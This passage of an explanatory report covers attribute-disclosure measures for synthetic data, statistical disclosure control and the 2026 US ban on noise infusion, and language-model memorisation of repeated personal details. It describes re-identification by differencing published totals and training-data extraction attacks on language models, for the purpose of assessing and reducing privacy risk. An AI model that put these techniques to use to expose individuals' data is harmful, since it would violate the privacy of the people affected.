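CAP requires an exact match, and matches become rarer as the intruder learns more about the person. Hittmeir, Mayer and Ekelhart (2020), in *A Baseline for Attribute Disclosure Risk in Synthetic Data*, point out that an intruder who finds no exact match would not give up. The intruder can look for synthetic records that match five of the six known characteristics, then four. More generally, the intruder can train any standard classifier on the synthetic data and use it to predict a real person's value.

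Hittmeir and colleagues tested this on survey data from 1,473 married women in Indonesia. They used six known characteristics to predict each woman's contraceptive method from three possible values. In synthetic data from one program, synthpop, an average of 611 women had no exact match. Counting these cases as failed predictions gave an accuracy of 30.7 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent when the intruder used the nearest matches, so the exact-match approach had understated the risk.

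They also combined the votes of six classifiers. This attack was right 38.4 to 55.0 per cent of the time, depending on how they had generated the synthetic data. An intruder who always guessed the most common method would have been right 42.7 per cent of the time. With the original data, the nearest-match attack was right 84.0 per cent of the time. The best attack on synthetic data therefore beat the constant guess by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 41 points for the original data.

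The generator with the lowest accuracy, the Synthetic Data Vault, gave the intruder no advantage over the simple guess. But its data were also of little use for predicting contraceptive choice. Hittmeir and colleagues stress that this conflict is unavoidable when researchers want to predict the sensitive value itself.

### RAPID

*RAPID* (2026) proposes a measure of the same name that includes a baseline in each person's score. The evaluator trains a model on the synthetic data and then enters each real person's key variables. Let g be the probability that the model assigns to the person's true value, and let b be the share of people in the original data who have that value. The person's score is:

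r = (g − b) / (1 − b)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than the overall rate, and a score of 1 means it gives the correct value a probability of 1. RAPID is the share of people whose score exceeds a threshold, 0.3 by default.

If the model's probabilities equal the proportions in case A's two groups, each of the 12 men has a score of (1 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03) = 1. The 18 other patients with the diagnosis have scores slightly below zero. But the 970 patients without the diagnosis each have a score of (0.982 − 0.97)/(1 − 0.97) = 0.39, which is also above the threshold. RAPID is therefore 98.2 per cent, although an outsider learns almost nothing about most of these people from the release.

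The paper says the baseline correction stops common values from inflating the risk, but in this example it does the opposite. The overall rate gives a 97 per cent chance of "no diagnosis". The largest possible improvement is therefore 3 percentage points, so a gain of 1.2 points looks substantial. With a threshold of 0.4, only the 12 men would count as at risk. Reporting results separately for each value, as the paper does in its own test, would also show the difference.

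For continuous values such as income, RAPID counts a person as at risk if the prediction is within a chosen relative error, 10 per cent by default. This resembles the p% rule for business totals, which is also based on how closely someone can estimate a figure. However, RAPID's measure for continuous values does not subtract a baseline. If everyone in a dataset earned nearly the same amount, it would count most of them as at risk even if the key variables revealed nothing.

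The paper tests RAPID's measure for categories on simulated health records of 1,000 people, varying how strongly disease status depended on their other characteristics. RAPID rose from 0.25 with no dependence to 0.97 with the strongest. Because the score is above zero even when there is nothing to learn, it needs a baseline for comparison. The paper suggests repeatedly shuffling the sensitive values and recalculating RAPID, then choosing a threshold at which the real result exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

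In a test on US census data, the task was to predict which of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. RAPID was about 72 per cent at the default threshold and less than 5 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. Raab analysed a larger version of the same dataset, also with synthetic data from synthpop, and obtained a DiSCO of 2.1 per cent for income. Her figure is not directly comparable with the RAPID figures because she assumed that the intruder knew only four characteristics, whereas the RAPID test used most of the other variables. The results still show that a percentage "at risk" means little without the measure, the threshold and the intruder's assumed knowledge.

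RAPID's formula can be applied directly to a trained model. The hospital could use its diagnostic model's probabilities as g, without creating any synthetic data. In case B, g would be the probability that the text generator completes the sentence with the woman's address. The baseline for one person's address is close to zero, so r would almost equal g. The choice of baseline therefore matters much more for a shared value than for a repeated personal value.

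### The 2025 consensus framework

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 technical experts to agree on how to measure these risks. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members score statements anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then score again. The panel first reviewed a report on existing measures, then completed three rounds of scoring on a five-point scale.

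The organisers stopped when the scores no longer changed significantly between rounds. They did not require agreement, to avoid pressuring members into it. They counted a statement as having consensus if the middle half of the scores spanned no more than one point, and used the median to determine whether the panel agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. The panel agreed with 10 of the 11 statements and was uncertain about the other, which proposed a numerical benchmark for membership disclosure.

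Several of the agreed recommendations concern attribute disclosure:

- The organisation that holds the data should decide which key variables an intruder might know.
- Evaluators should measure the risk for all records, not just for those they expect to be vulnerable.
- Only people whose data went into the model can suffer attribute disclosure in the relevant sense.
- Evaluators should compare the accuracy of predictions about these people with the accuracy for people whose data the organisation held back from training.
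- The risk is unacceptable only if both this difference and the accuracy itself are too high.

Pilgram and colleagues illustrate the last recommendation with a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than chance. Scores of 0.4 for people in the training data and 0.1 for others differ by a large amount, but the predictions are useless. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 differ by the same amount, but the intruder can predict the sensitive value accurately.

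Comparing with held-back people would change the result for case A. If the hospital trained its generator on eight of the 12 men, the synthetic data might predict the diagnosis of the other four just as well. The difference would then be close to zero, so the framework would not classify the pattern as attribute disclosure, but DiSCO and RAPID would both count the men. Researchers disagree about which baseline is right.

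The choice also matters in practice. Raab tried a similar comparison on the Polish question about working abroad. DiSCO was 49.3 per cent for people in the training data and 31.3 per cent for those held back, a difference of 18 percentage points. Excluding the common answer "no" had left only 2.5 per cent.

The panel's agreement carries some weight, since its members work on these measures and all took part in every round. But the organisers recruited mainly from the editorial board of one specialist journal and the committees of one conference, and deliberately left out patients' representatives and members of ethics committees. The recommendation about who can suffer attribute disclosure is partly an ethical judgement, and a broader panel might have reached a different conclusion.

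### Why individual scores and averages can disagree

The table brings together the results for case A, assuming that the synthetic data reproduce both groups exactly.

| Measure | 12 men with the diagnosis | 18 others with the diagnosis | 970 without the diagnosis | All 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | Average 0.965 |
| CAP from the overall rate alone | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Average 0.942 |
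| Is the most likely value correct? | Yes | No | Yes | 98.2% correct |
| DiSCO | Counted | Not counted | Not counted | 1.2% |
| RAPID score | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.39 | 98.2% at risk |

The average CAP is only 0.023 above its baseline. Accuracy changes just as little, since an outsider who guessed "no diagnosis" for everyone would already be right 97 per cent of the time. Yet the release lets an outsider infer the diagnosis of 12 men with certainty. These 12 barely move the average because it weights every patient equally and the outsider learns almost nothing about 970 others.

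A figure for the whole dataset can also exaggerate the risk. DiSCO for the question about working abroad and RAPID for case A are both high because they count many people who have a common value. With individual scores, the data holder can see which people the total counts and how far each person's score is from the baseline.

The data holder can't always predict whose scores will be high, so the panel recommended testing all records. The 12 men are not unusual in age, sex or postcode, and none is unique in the release. If the hospital tested only patients with rare combinations of characteristics, it would miss these men.

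Averages across several synthetic datasets can hide a risk in the same way. Suppose the hospital's generator gives each synthetic man in the group a 95 per cent chance of having the diagnosis, and each file contains 12 such men. In about 54 per cent of files, all 12 will have the diagnosis and DiSCO will count the real men in the group. In the rest, at least one synthetic man will not have it, and DiSCO will count none of the real men. The average contribution to DiSCO is about 0.65 per cent, but no single file has that value. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for individual files as well as the average, and note that the result for the file the organisation intends to publish may be the most relevant to a decision about release.

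## How do statistical offices limit disclosure, and what does each method cost?

If a planned table fails a disclosure test, the office can publish less detail, or it can keep the detail and randomly change some of the figures. Both approaches have drawbacks, and statisticians have argued for decades over how to balance them. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned the Census Bureau from making random changes.

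### Coarsening

An office can coarsen a table by grouping ages into bands, merging small areas into larger ones, printing ranges instead of exact figures, or rounding.

Merging categories can protect a value that a whole group shares. If the hospital in case A widens its age band from 40–44 to 35–49, the band takes in 28 more men from the postcode, two of whom have the diagnosis. The table then shows 14 diagnosed men out of 40. An outsider who knows a man of 42 would put his chance of having the diagnosis at 35 per cent instead of being certain. That is still far above the overall rate of 3 per cent. The wider band also hides the cluster from researchers.

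Rounding does not protect these men. If the hospital rounds every count to the nearest 5, the count of 12 diagnosed men becomes 10, the zero stays zero and the row total also becomes 10. The table still shows that everyone in the row has the diagnosis.

In *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, a guide for data users in North Carolina, Quinterno (2026) adds that rounded figures may not sum to the published totals. He also warns that merging areas hurts rural and tribal communities most. Of the state's incorporated municipalities, 59 per cent have 2,500 or fewer residents, so figures for a merged area may not describe any one of them well.

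### Suppression and differencing

A reader can often recover a single suppressed figure by subtraction, as this version of case A shows.

| Case A | Diagnosis | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 40 to 44 in the postcode | withheld | 0 | 12 |
| All other patients | 18 | 970 | 988 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A reader can recover the missing figure by subtraction, as 12 − 0 or 30 − 18, which statisticians call differencing. To prevent this, the hospital has to withhold at least one more figure in the same row and one more in the same column (complementary or secondary suppression). But if it withholds the 0 and the 18, a reader can subtract the remaining 970 from its column total and recover the 0. The hospital must therefore withhold all four figures and publish only the totals.

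This protects the 12 men well, because a reader can tell only that between none and all of them have the diagnosis. But the hospital has also had to withhold the 18 and the 970, although neither count by itself would have revealed anyone's diagnosis.

In a larger table, an office can usually choose which extra figures to withhold, and it looks for the combination that loses the least information. It also has to check how narrow a range the published figures imply for each withheld one. If the totals imply that a firm's withheld turnover lies between 690 and 710, its competitors have a close estimate.

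Subtracting one table from another can also disclose a diagnosis. Suppose the hospital publishes the wider age band, in which 14 of 40 men have the diagnosis, and a second table for men aged 35 to 39 and 45 to 49, in which 2 of 28 do. Subtraction then shows that the remaining 12 men all have it. Quinterno notes that an office may have to withhold figures in several other tables to protect one value, and that those gaps can lead to further gaps.

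### How safe-looking totals combine

A reader can also work out an individual value by combining several coarsened figures. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) demonstrates this with an example about breweries. Dwork is a pioneer of differential privacy, and other leading researchers in the field co-signed her post.

She builds on Nathan Goldschlag's account of county employment statistics. An employment total for one or two breweries reveals the size of a brewery's workforce, just as a count of one or two exposes a person. If a county has more breweries and the office still withholds the total as a precaution, someone considering opening another may decide that the market is too uncertain.

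Dwork adds the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The office publishes totals for each town and each industry, but never a figure for a single business. The workforce figures in this table are invented.

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 30 | 8 | A = 38 |
| South Bend | 20 | 12 | B = 32 |
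| Published total | C = 50 | D = 20 | |

From these four totals, a reader can work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 18 and 38 employees. In Dwork's example, that brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned. Suppose the office also publishes a fifth total, E, for the two publicly owned businesses, which is 30 + 12 = 42. C and E together count the North Bend brewery twice, and count the two South Bend businesses once each. Subtracting B removes South Bend:

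North Bend brewery = (C + E − B) / 2 = (50 + 42 − 32) / 2 = 30

The reader can then calculate the other three workforces too, without owning any of the businesses or knowing anything about them beforehand.

An office that required at least three contributors to a total would have withheld all five of these figures, since each covers only two businesses. But totals for larger groups can also reveal a single firm's figure. A total for ten firms and a total for nine of them can both pass the tests, and subtracting one from the other gives the tenth firm's figure. Offices turned to random changes partly because they could not foresee every such combination.

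### Sampling and swapping

*Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (Desfontaines) describes sampling as randomly removing some records before publication. An intruder who finds a matching record then can't be sure it belongs to the person they are looking for, because that person's record may have been removed.

Sampling does much less to protect a value that everyone in a group shares. If the hospital published a random half of its records, about six of the 12 men would appear, all with the diagnosis. If only six of the 12 had it, the chance of drawing exactly those six would be 1 in 924, so an outsider could safely conclude that the diagnosis was very common in the group. Sampling would also make other figures less precise. An analyst who estimated the true total of 30 diagnosed patients by doubling the number in the sample would typically be wrong by about 5.

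Record swapping exchanges some characteristics, usually location, between similar records. Quinterno gives the example of a census block with one Asian American household, which the office could swap with a household in the next block that is identical except for race. The town's totals stay the same, but a reader can no longer be sure that the household in the table is in that block.

Suppose the hospital gives each of the 12 men a 10 per cent chance of swapping postcodes with an undiagnosed man of the same age elsewhere. The chance that none of them is swapped, leaving the table unchanged, is 28 per cent. On average just over one is swapped, so a typical table would show 11 diagnosed men out of 12. An outsider who guessed that any one of them had the diagnosis would still nearly always be right. To hide the pattern, the hospital would have to swap so many men that its figures for the postcode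 became worthless.

Swapping leaves totals for large areas intact but weakens the relationship between where people live and their other characteristics. Readers can't see which figures have changed, and if the office keeps the swapping rate secret, they can't tell how much error to allow for.

### Cell-key perturbation and differentially private noise

An office can instead leave the records alone and change the counts. If it made a new random change for each request, a user could ask for the same count many times and average the answers to estimate the true count. The cell-key method avoids this problem. *Application of Statistical Disclosure Control methods to protect the confidentiality* (Młodak and Józefowski, 2025) lists it among the techniques that statisticians developed for censuses.

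The office gives every record a permanent random number, its record key. To publish a count, software adds up the record keys of the people in the cell and keeps the last digits of the sum as the cell key. A fixed lookup table then converts the cell key and the true count into a small change, such as −1, 0 or +1. If three people have the keys 17, 58 and 64, the sum is 139 and a two-digit cell key is 39, for which the lookup table might specify no change. The same three people always produce the same cell key, so their count receives the same change in every published table and repeating the query reveals nothing new.

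ONS makes small random changes to its 2021 census counts. These are effective against differencing because a reader who subtracts one count from another also subtracts the unknown changes, so an apparent difference of 1 might really be 0 or 2. But rows and columns no longer add up exactly, and a change of 1 is large relative to a count of 3.

The method does little to protect the men in case A. If the hospital published 13 diagnosed men and 1 undiagnosed man instead of 12 and 0, an outsider would still conclude that nearly all of them had the diagnosis.

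Differential privacy also adds random noise to a statistic. The office sets the spread of the noise using epsilon and the most that one person could change the figure. A smaller epsilon means more noise. The protection does not depend on keeping the method secret, so the office can publish epsilon and the distribution of the noise, and analysts can allow for the error. Here too, if all 12 men in a group share an attribute, the published counts may be something like 14 with it and 1 without, which still reveals the pattern. The guarantee limits the effect of one man's record, but the other 11 records show the same pattern.

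Merging the men with a more varied group and withholding the figures are the only methods that reduce disclosure much in case A with a moderate loss of accuracy elsewhere. The random methods work best where a disclosure depends on one or two people.

### The US census from 1990 to 2020

Dwork says coarsening and suppression worked well enough for most national series, such as the main economic indicators, but failed for business and population data with fine geographic or industrial detail. US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent's answers, but users kept asking for data on smaller areas and narrower categories, so the Bureau introduced swapping for the 1990 census. It has added noise to the data behind its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002, and it adopted differential privacy for OnTheMap, its commuting statistics, in 2008.

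According to Desfontaines, swapping remained the main protection for the census until 2010. The Bureau then concluded from its own experiments that someone could reconstruct individual records from the published tables, though critics dispute those experiments. He says the Bureau tried several alternatives and chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

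The 2020 system added noise to counts at every level of geography, from the whole country down to the census block. It then adjusted the results to remove negative numbers and make the counts for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones. The Bureau left a few figures exact, including each state's total population. In June 2021 it announced a total epsilon of 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing units. Desfontaines says the Bureau chose its parameters to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide strong provable guarantees.

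The published figures were less accurate than those of 2010, and users could now see how inaccurate they were. Desfontaines reports that this angered many demographers and social scientists, who had to change how they worked with the data. Swapping had also introduced errors into earlier censuses, but users had found those easier to ignore.

The Census Bureau nevertheless intended to use differential privacy again in 2030, according to Dwork. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes a working group that considered ten ways of protecting the population totals of census blocks, including suppression, rounding, synthetic data and three kinds of swapping. The group judged them by criteria such as whether an office could aim for a chosen level of accuracy and track how disclosure risk accumulates over time.

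### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) overturned those plans. The order took effect on 4 June 2026 and covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release.

It defines three categories of method. Coarsening reduces "the level of detail or specificity of published statistics", for example through rounding, grouping or ranges. Suppression means "expressly redacting certain values". Noise infusion means "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The agencies must prefer coarsening. They may use suppression only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. They may not use noise infusion.

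The order also states that it does not override any law, so the Bureau's duty of confidentiality remains. Acting director George Cook told a conference of statisticians on 2 August that the Bureau's interpretation of that duty had not changed.

The order does not name any techniques, so the Census Bureau had to decide which ones the order covered. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says noise infusion includes swapping and synthetic data. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) and *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick) give more detail from the August conference and from an internal policy that the Bureau's disclosure review board updated in July.

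| Method | The Bureau's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rounding, merging categories, ranges | Preferred |
| Suppression | Last resort |
| Random subsampling | Allowed |
| Probabilistic rounding | Allowed if the Bureau approves it for the particular product, but not for the 2030 census |
| Record swapping | Banned |
| Differential privacy and other random perturbation | Banned |
| Synthetic data | Banned as the final protection for a published product; allowed for uses such as filling in missing answers and testing code |

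The boundary between permitted and banned methods is hard to justify by their effect on a published figure. Probabilistic rounding to a multiple of 5 changes a count of 12 to 10 with a probability of 60 per cent and to 15 with a probability of 40 per cent, which is the same as adding −2 or +3 at random. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, said swapping was banned because it changes the values of protected records. Jarosz and colleagues likewise describe the permitted random methods as leaving the underlying records intact. But cell-key perturbation also leaves the records intact, and it usually changes a count by less than rounding does.

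The ban has several exceptions. It does not affect statistics the Bureau has already published. The Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. Researchers may use other methods in papers that carry a disclaimer saying the views are their own. The Bureau's statistics on employers and households, which rely on state unemployment insurance records, will keep their noise for now because agreements with about a dozen states require it.

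### The reasons for the ban and the objections to it

The department gives accuracy and public trust as its reasons. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence, and that the order favored coarsening to "maintain public confidence in our data". Bureau officials argued in August that noise changes published statistics in ways that are hard to explain, and that users can see and account for the effects of coarsening and suppression.

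This argument has some merit, because readers can see that a blank cell is missing a figure but can't tell from a published 13 that the true count was 12. It works better against swapping at a secret rate than against differential privacy, since an office that uses differential privacy can publish the likely size of the errors. Jarosz and colleagues, who attended the conference session, say the officials supported their reasons with anecdotes but no substantial research.

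Data users dispute that the order will make statistics more accurate. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from an association of people who work with public data, says modern methods are in many cases more accurate than rounding. Suppose 100 neighbourhoods each have two residents who speak a certain language. Rounding to the nearest 5 turns every count into zero, so they add up to zero instead of 200. If the office instead adds −1, 0 or +1 to each count with equal probability, most of the errors cancel out and the sum will usually be within 16 of the true total.

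Rounding would be more accurate in other cases. A user who needed only the citywide figure could look up a separately rounded total of 200, which would be exactly right. With enough noise, differentially private counts would be worse than rounded ones for almost any purpose. Accuracy depends on how much protection an office wants and on what users do with the figures, so banning one category of method can't guarantee accuracy.

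Other objections concern who should decide. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical expertise. According to Quinterno, the department considers the ban a policy choice it can make internally.

Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a US data policy organisation, accepts part of that argument. He distinguishes the policy decision about how much risk to accept from the statistical decision about how to achieve that level. He points out that the Bureau's staff long presented the choice of epsilon as technical when it was a judgement about acceptable risk. At least three speakers at the August session used the same distinction to criticise the order. In their view, the department may decide to put accuracy first, but statisticians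 should choose the method. If the department had only told the Bureau to put accuracy first, the Bureau could have used a larger epsilon or swapped fewer households.

Some critics question the department's motives. Dwork attributes the order to political interest and quotes a think tank, the Center for Renewing America, which objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. Jarosz and colleagues say leaked plans for 2030 use the order as a pretext for dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the main census form. These are reasons to be suspicious of how officials might use the order, but they don't establish why the department issued it.

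The loss of detail is much less disputed. The Bureau itself says that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount of data it publishes, especially for small areas and small groups. John Abowd, its former chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. Officials at the conference said that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race than later files, no figures for the voting-age population, and block-level data for only some areas. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 so users can comment on its new approach before the 2030 census.

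It is less clear how much protection people will have. Officials said they would still withdraw a record if they discovered that a reader could re-identify someone in a product. But Hart's list of unanswered questions includes how the Bureau will assess disclosure risk now that it can no longer rely on differential privacy's formal accounting. The Bureau needs an answer because readers can combine tables even when each one has been coarsened separately, as Dwork's brewery example shows.

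### What happened to the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey was the first large product affected. This annual survey provides the only local estimates for most of the 40-odd topics it covers, including income, housing costs and languages spoken at home. CTData's *Differential Privacy*, a guide for users in Connecticut, cites Abowd's list of affected products, which includes all of the survey's tables and its public file of individual records.

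The Bureau normally publishes one-year estimates in September, but on 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had not set a date for the 2025 estimates because it was assessing the order's impact and looking for compliant ways to release the tables later in the year. Businesses and other users protested. Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data* describes a letter urging the department to help the Bureau resolve the problem, on the grounds that communities and businesses need timely data to make decisions.

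On 13 October, the Bureau set a date for the one-year tables but still had none for the file of individual records or the five-year estimates (Census State Data Centers, 2026). It published the tables on 29 October, about six weeks later than usual. An article shared by the Census State Data Centers (2026) called them the survey's first release since the policy took effect.

It is unclear how the Bureau protected these tables. It interprets the order as still allowing it to coarsen or withhold figures, or to use a few random methods. A Census Bureau notice from October 2026 gives minimum populations of 65,000 for areas in the main tables and 20,000 for areas in a simpler supplementary set. Those limits keep the smallest areas out of the one-year release, but users don't know what the Bureau did to the figures for the remaining areas, so they can't tell whether a missing or less detailed figure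 is due to the order.

The five-year estimates matter more for small communities because they combine five years of responses and cover places of every size. They usually appear in December, but on 4 December 2026 the Census Bureau said it was working towards a release in January 2027. According to Jarosz and colleagues, this edition will combine four years of data with the old protections and one year with the new ones. Quinterno warns that the mixture may make the estimates less accurate and less usable. The 2029 edition will be the first five-year edition with no added noise.

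### Poland's perturbed microdata

Statistics Poland has an online portal where users can define their own areas and calculate their own statistics. Młodak and Józefowski, who describe its development, say the portal displays a figure only if it covers at least three units, such as farms or people, and in some cases at least ten. Users might still recover a hidden figure by subtracting the results of several queries. With a fixed set of tables, the office could look for such combinations and withhold extra figures, but portal users have so much freedom that no algorithm could do this reliably.

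The office therefore changes the individual records before users can query them. Młodak and Józefowski tested the method on the 2020 agricultural census, which had 1,317,400 records and 81 variables. For categories, such as whether a farm breeds sheep, the software groups similar farms and replaces their answers with ones typical of the group, a technique called microaggregation. For quantities, such as land area or the number of cattle, it adds random noise designed to preserve the relationships between variables. A user who isolates one farm by subtraction should get only its altered values.

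The drawbacks of this flexibility are distorted data and extra work for the office. An analyst who knows the data has to choose the settings for each dataset, and may have to choose them again whenever the data change. Like other methods, microaggregation also doesn't hide a value that a whole group shares. If every farm in a group breeds sheep, the typical answer is "yes", so the software leaves all their answers unchanged.

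## When does a model memorise a value repeated across records?

Because each training record adds a term to the loss, a repeated value influences a model more than a value that occurs once. In a toy version of case A, suppose the model has a single parameter w for men in the group, gives each of them a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)) of having the diagnosis, and has a regulariser that adds w²/2 to the loss. If the training data contain one such man and he has the diagnosis, the loss is lowest when the model's probability is 60 per cent. That probability rises to 85 per cent with 12 diagnosed men and 94 per cent with 50, because each extra record adds to the benefit of a confident prediction while the penalty for a given w stays the same.

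The result would be the same if the 12 records described 12 visits by one man, so the number of copies doesn't show whether a model has learned something about a group or about one person.

Real models have far more parameters, and a language model can retain a value that occurred only once in its training data. Researchers needed a way to measure this retention before they could study it.

### Exposure

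Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure called exposure. The tester lists every value the secret could have had, puts each one into the same sentence, and ranks them by the probability the model assigns. If |R| is the number of candidates, then:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

A five-digit number has 100,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true number first, its exposure is log₂ 100,000 − log₂ 1, or about 16.6 bits. The exposure would be 15.6 bits if the number ranked second, 1 bit if it ranked halfway down the list and 0 if it ranked last. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an outsider needs when trying the candidates in the model's order.

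A value can have high exposure even if the model does not readily print it. In one of the experiments, the model ranked the true nine-digit number first out of a billion, but the number began with 2 and the most likely digit after the opening words was 0. A casual user would not have come across the number, but someone who knew the first few digits or searched systematically could have recovered it.

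The measure works best when all the candidates would be equally likely if the secret were not in the training data. Testers can arrange this by inserting a random value, known as a canary. A real address is harder to test, because a model that has learned which town the woman lives in may rank that town's streets highly even if her address was not in the training data.

Exposure is almost useless in case A. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only two candidates, so its exposure can't exceed 1 bit. A model that gave the men a 51 per cent chance of having the diagnosis would have the same exposure as one that gave them 99 per cent.

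### The first experiments with inserted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues inserted random secrets into the training data of several models and varied the number of copies.

| Model and training data | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small text model, 5 MB of financial news | 1 | Ranked first of a billion candidates |
| English–Vietnamese translator, 100,000 sentence pairs | 1 | About 1,000 times likelier than a random alternative |
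| The same translator | 4 | Fully memorised |
| Google's Smart Compose, over a billion word sequences | 10,000 | About 1,000 times likelier than a random alternative, but not extractable |

Google trained Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, on the emails of millions of users. Ten thousand copies had no more effect in Smart Compose than a single copy in the translator, partly because the dataset was so large and partly because the model made fewer passes over it. The number of copies therefore has to be judged against the size of the dataset. In case B, one email in 200 contains the address, a far larger share than four copies among 100,000 sentence pairs.

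The small text model had too few parameters to store all its training data, yet it memorised the number. Standard methods of preventing overfitting, such as dropout, made no difference. Only training with noise, the technique behind differentially private models, eliminated the memorisation.

Domingo-Ferrer objects that random canaries are outliers, so they are easy to detect and overstate the risk to ordinary data. This criticism is reasonable for judging the risk to a typical patient record. It has less force for addresses and telephone numbers, which, like canaries, a model can't predict from the surrounding text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues also tested ten real credit card and social security numbers in emails from the US company Enron that a regulator had made public, and could extract three.

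### What more copies do, and what removing them does

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied repetition in GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models. Its developers had trained it on the Pile, an 825 GB collection of text. The researchers sorted sequences from the Pile into bands by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and took 1,000 from each band. They gave the model the beginning of each sequence and counted it as extractable if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

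The extractable share rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. To check that the model wasn't just completing predictable text, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the sequences, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

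The content of a sequence matters too. In another family of models, T5, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were easier to extract than those with 159 to 196. Most sequences in the first group consisted mainly of blank space.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models generate sequences from their training data without being prompted for them. Models generated a sequence with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. If each copy had contributed equally, they would have generated it 10 times as often.

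Removing exact copies of text from the training data greatly reduces memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. The models they trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often. Kandpal and colleagues found a reduction of about 20 times.

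Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested the models from the C4 study and found that deduplication reduced extraction from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for sequences with fewer than 35 copies, but did not help for those with more than about 100. They suspected that the deduplication had missed near-identical copies.

### Why the address survives deduplication

If the company in case B ran a standard deduplication program on its 10,000 emails, the woman's address would probably still be in all 50. Such programs usually remove whole documents that closely resemble each other, or passages of at least 50 tokens that recur word for word. An address is shorter than that, and the emails around it differ. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) likewise notes that email addresses may appear in otherwise unique contexts. The program would catch the address only if it were part of a longer repeated passage, such as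 a signature block or a quoted message.

A model can combine copies of a sequence even when they differ. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, created 100 sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted ten versions of each into a different book. They fine-tuned a language model on the books (trained an existing model further), then tried to distinguish the inserted sequences from similar ones they had left out. They scored this test by its AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

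| Versions of each sequence in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Replacing four evenly spaced tokens was enough to evade a program that detects repeated passages of 50 tokens. Such near-duplicates are common in the Pile, where almost 30 per cent of the repeated sequences the researchers examined had at least one version with no more than four tokens changed.

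The 50 emails in case B have much less in common than these versions do. The experiment therefore shows that a model can combine differing copies, but it doesn't show how well a model would learn an address from 50 separate texts.

When a model has memorised a detail as part of a particular passage, an outsider's chance of extracting it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) tested prompts based on the text that came before an email address or Twitter handle in the training data. Paraphrasing the English prompts reduced the number of recovered details to between a quarter and a third of the original number, and paraphrasing them in another language reduced it to about a tenth.

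Knowing the wording of the training text may matter less in case B. If a detail always follows the same words, the model may produce it only after those words. But when the detail appears in many different texts, as in the woman's 50 emails, her name may be the only other thing they share, so the model may learn to associate the detail with her name. An outsider who knows her name may then not need the wording of any of the emails.

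Some direct evidence also suggests that document-level deduplication does little to protect personal details. *Leak It* (2026) tried to extract real identifiers from 500 documents using two versions of Pythia, another family of open language models. It succeeded for 12.8 per cent of documents with the standard version and 14.0 per cent with the deduplicated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against treating this as a general result about deduplication. Deduplication may have made little difference here because Pythia's developers compared whole documents, which would not remove an identifier that recurs in otherwise different ones.

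The company could instead look for repeated values. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* tests a version of deduplication that removes texts containing an email address that has already appeared. For the woman's address, this would delete up to 49 emails, including everything else in them. The paper also proposes an alternative that reduces the repetition without shrinking the dataset.

### How other people's data affect what a model memorises

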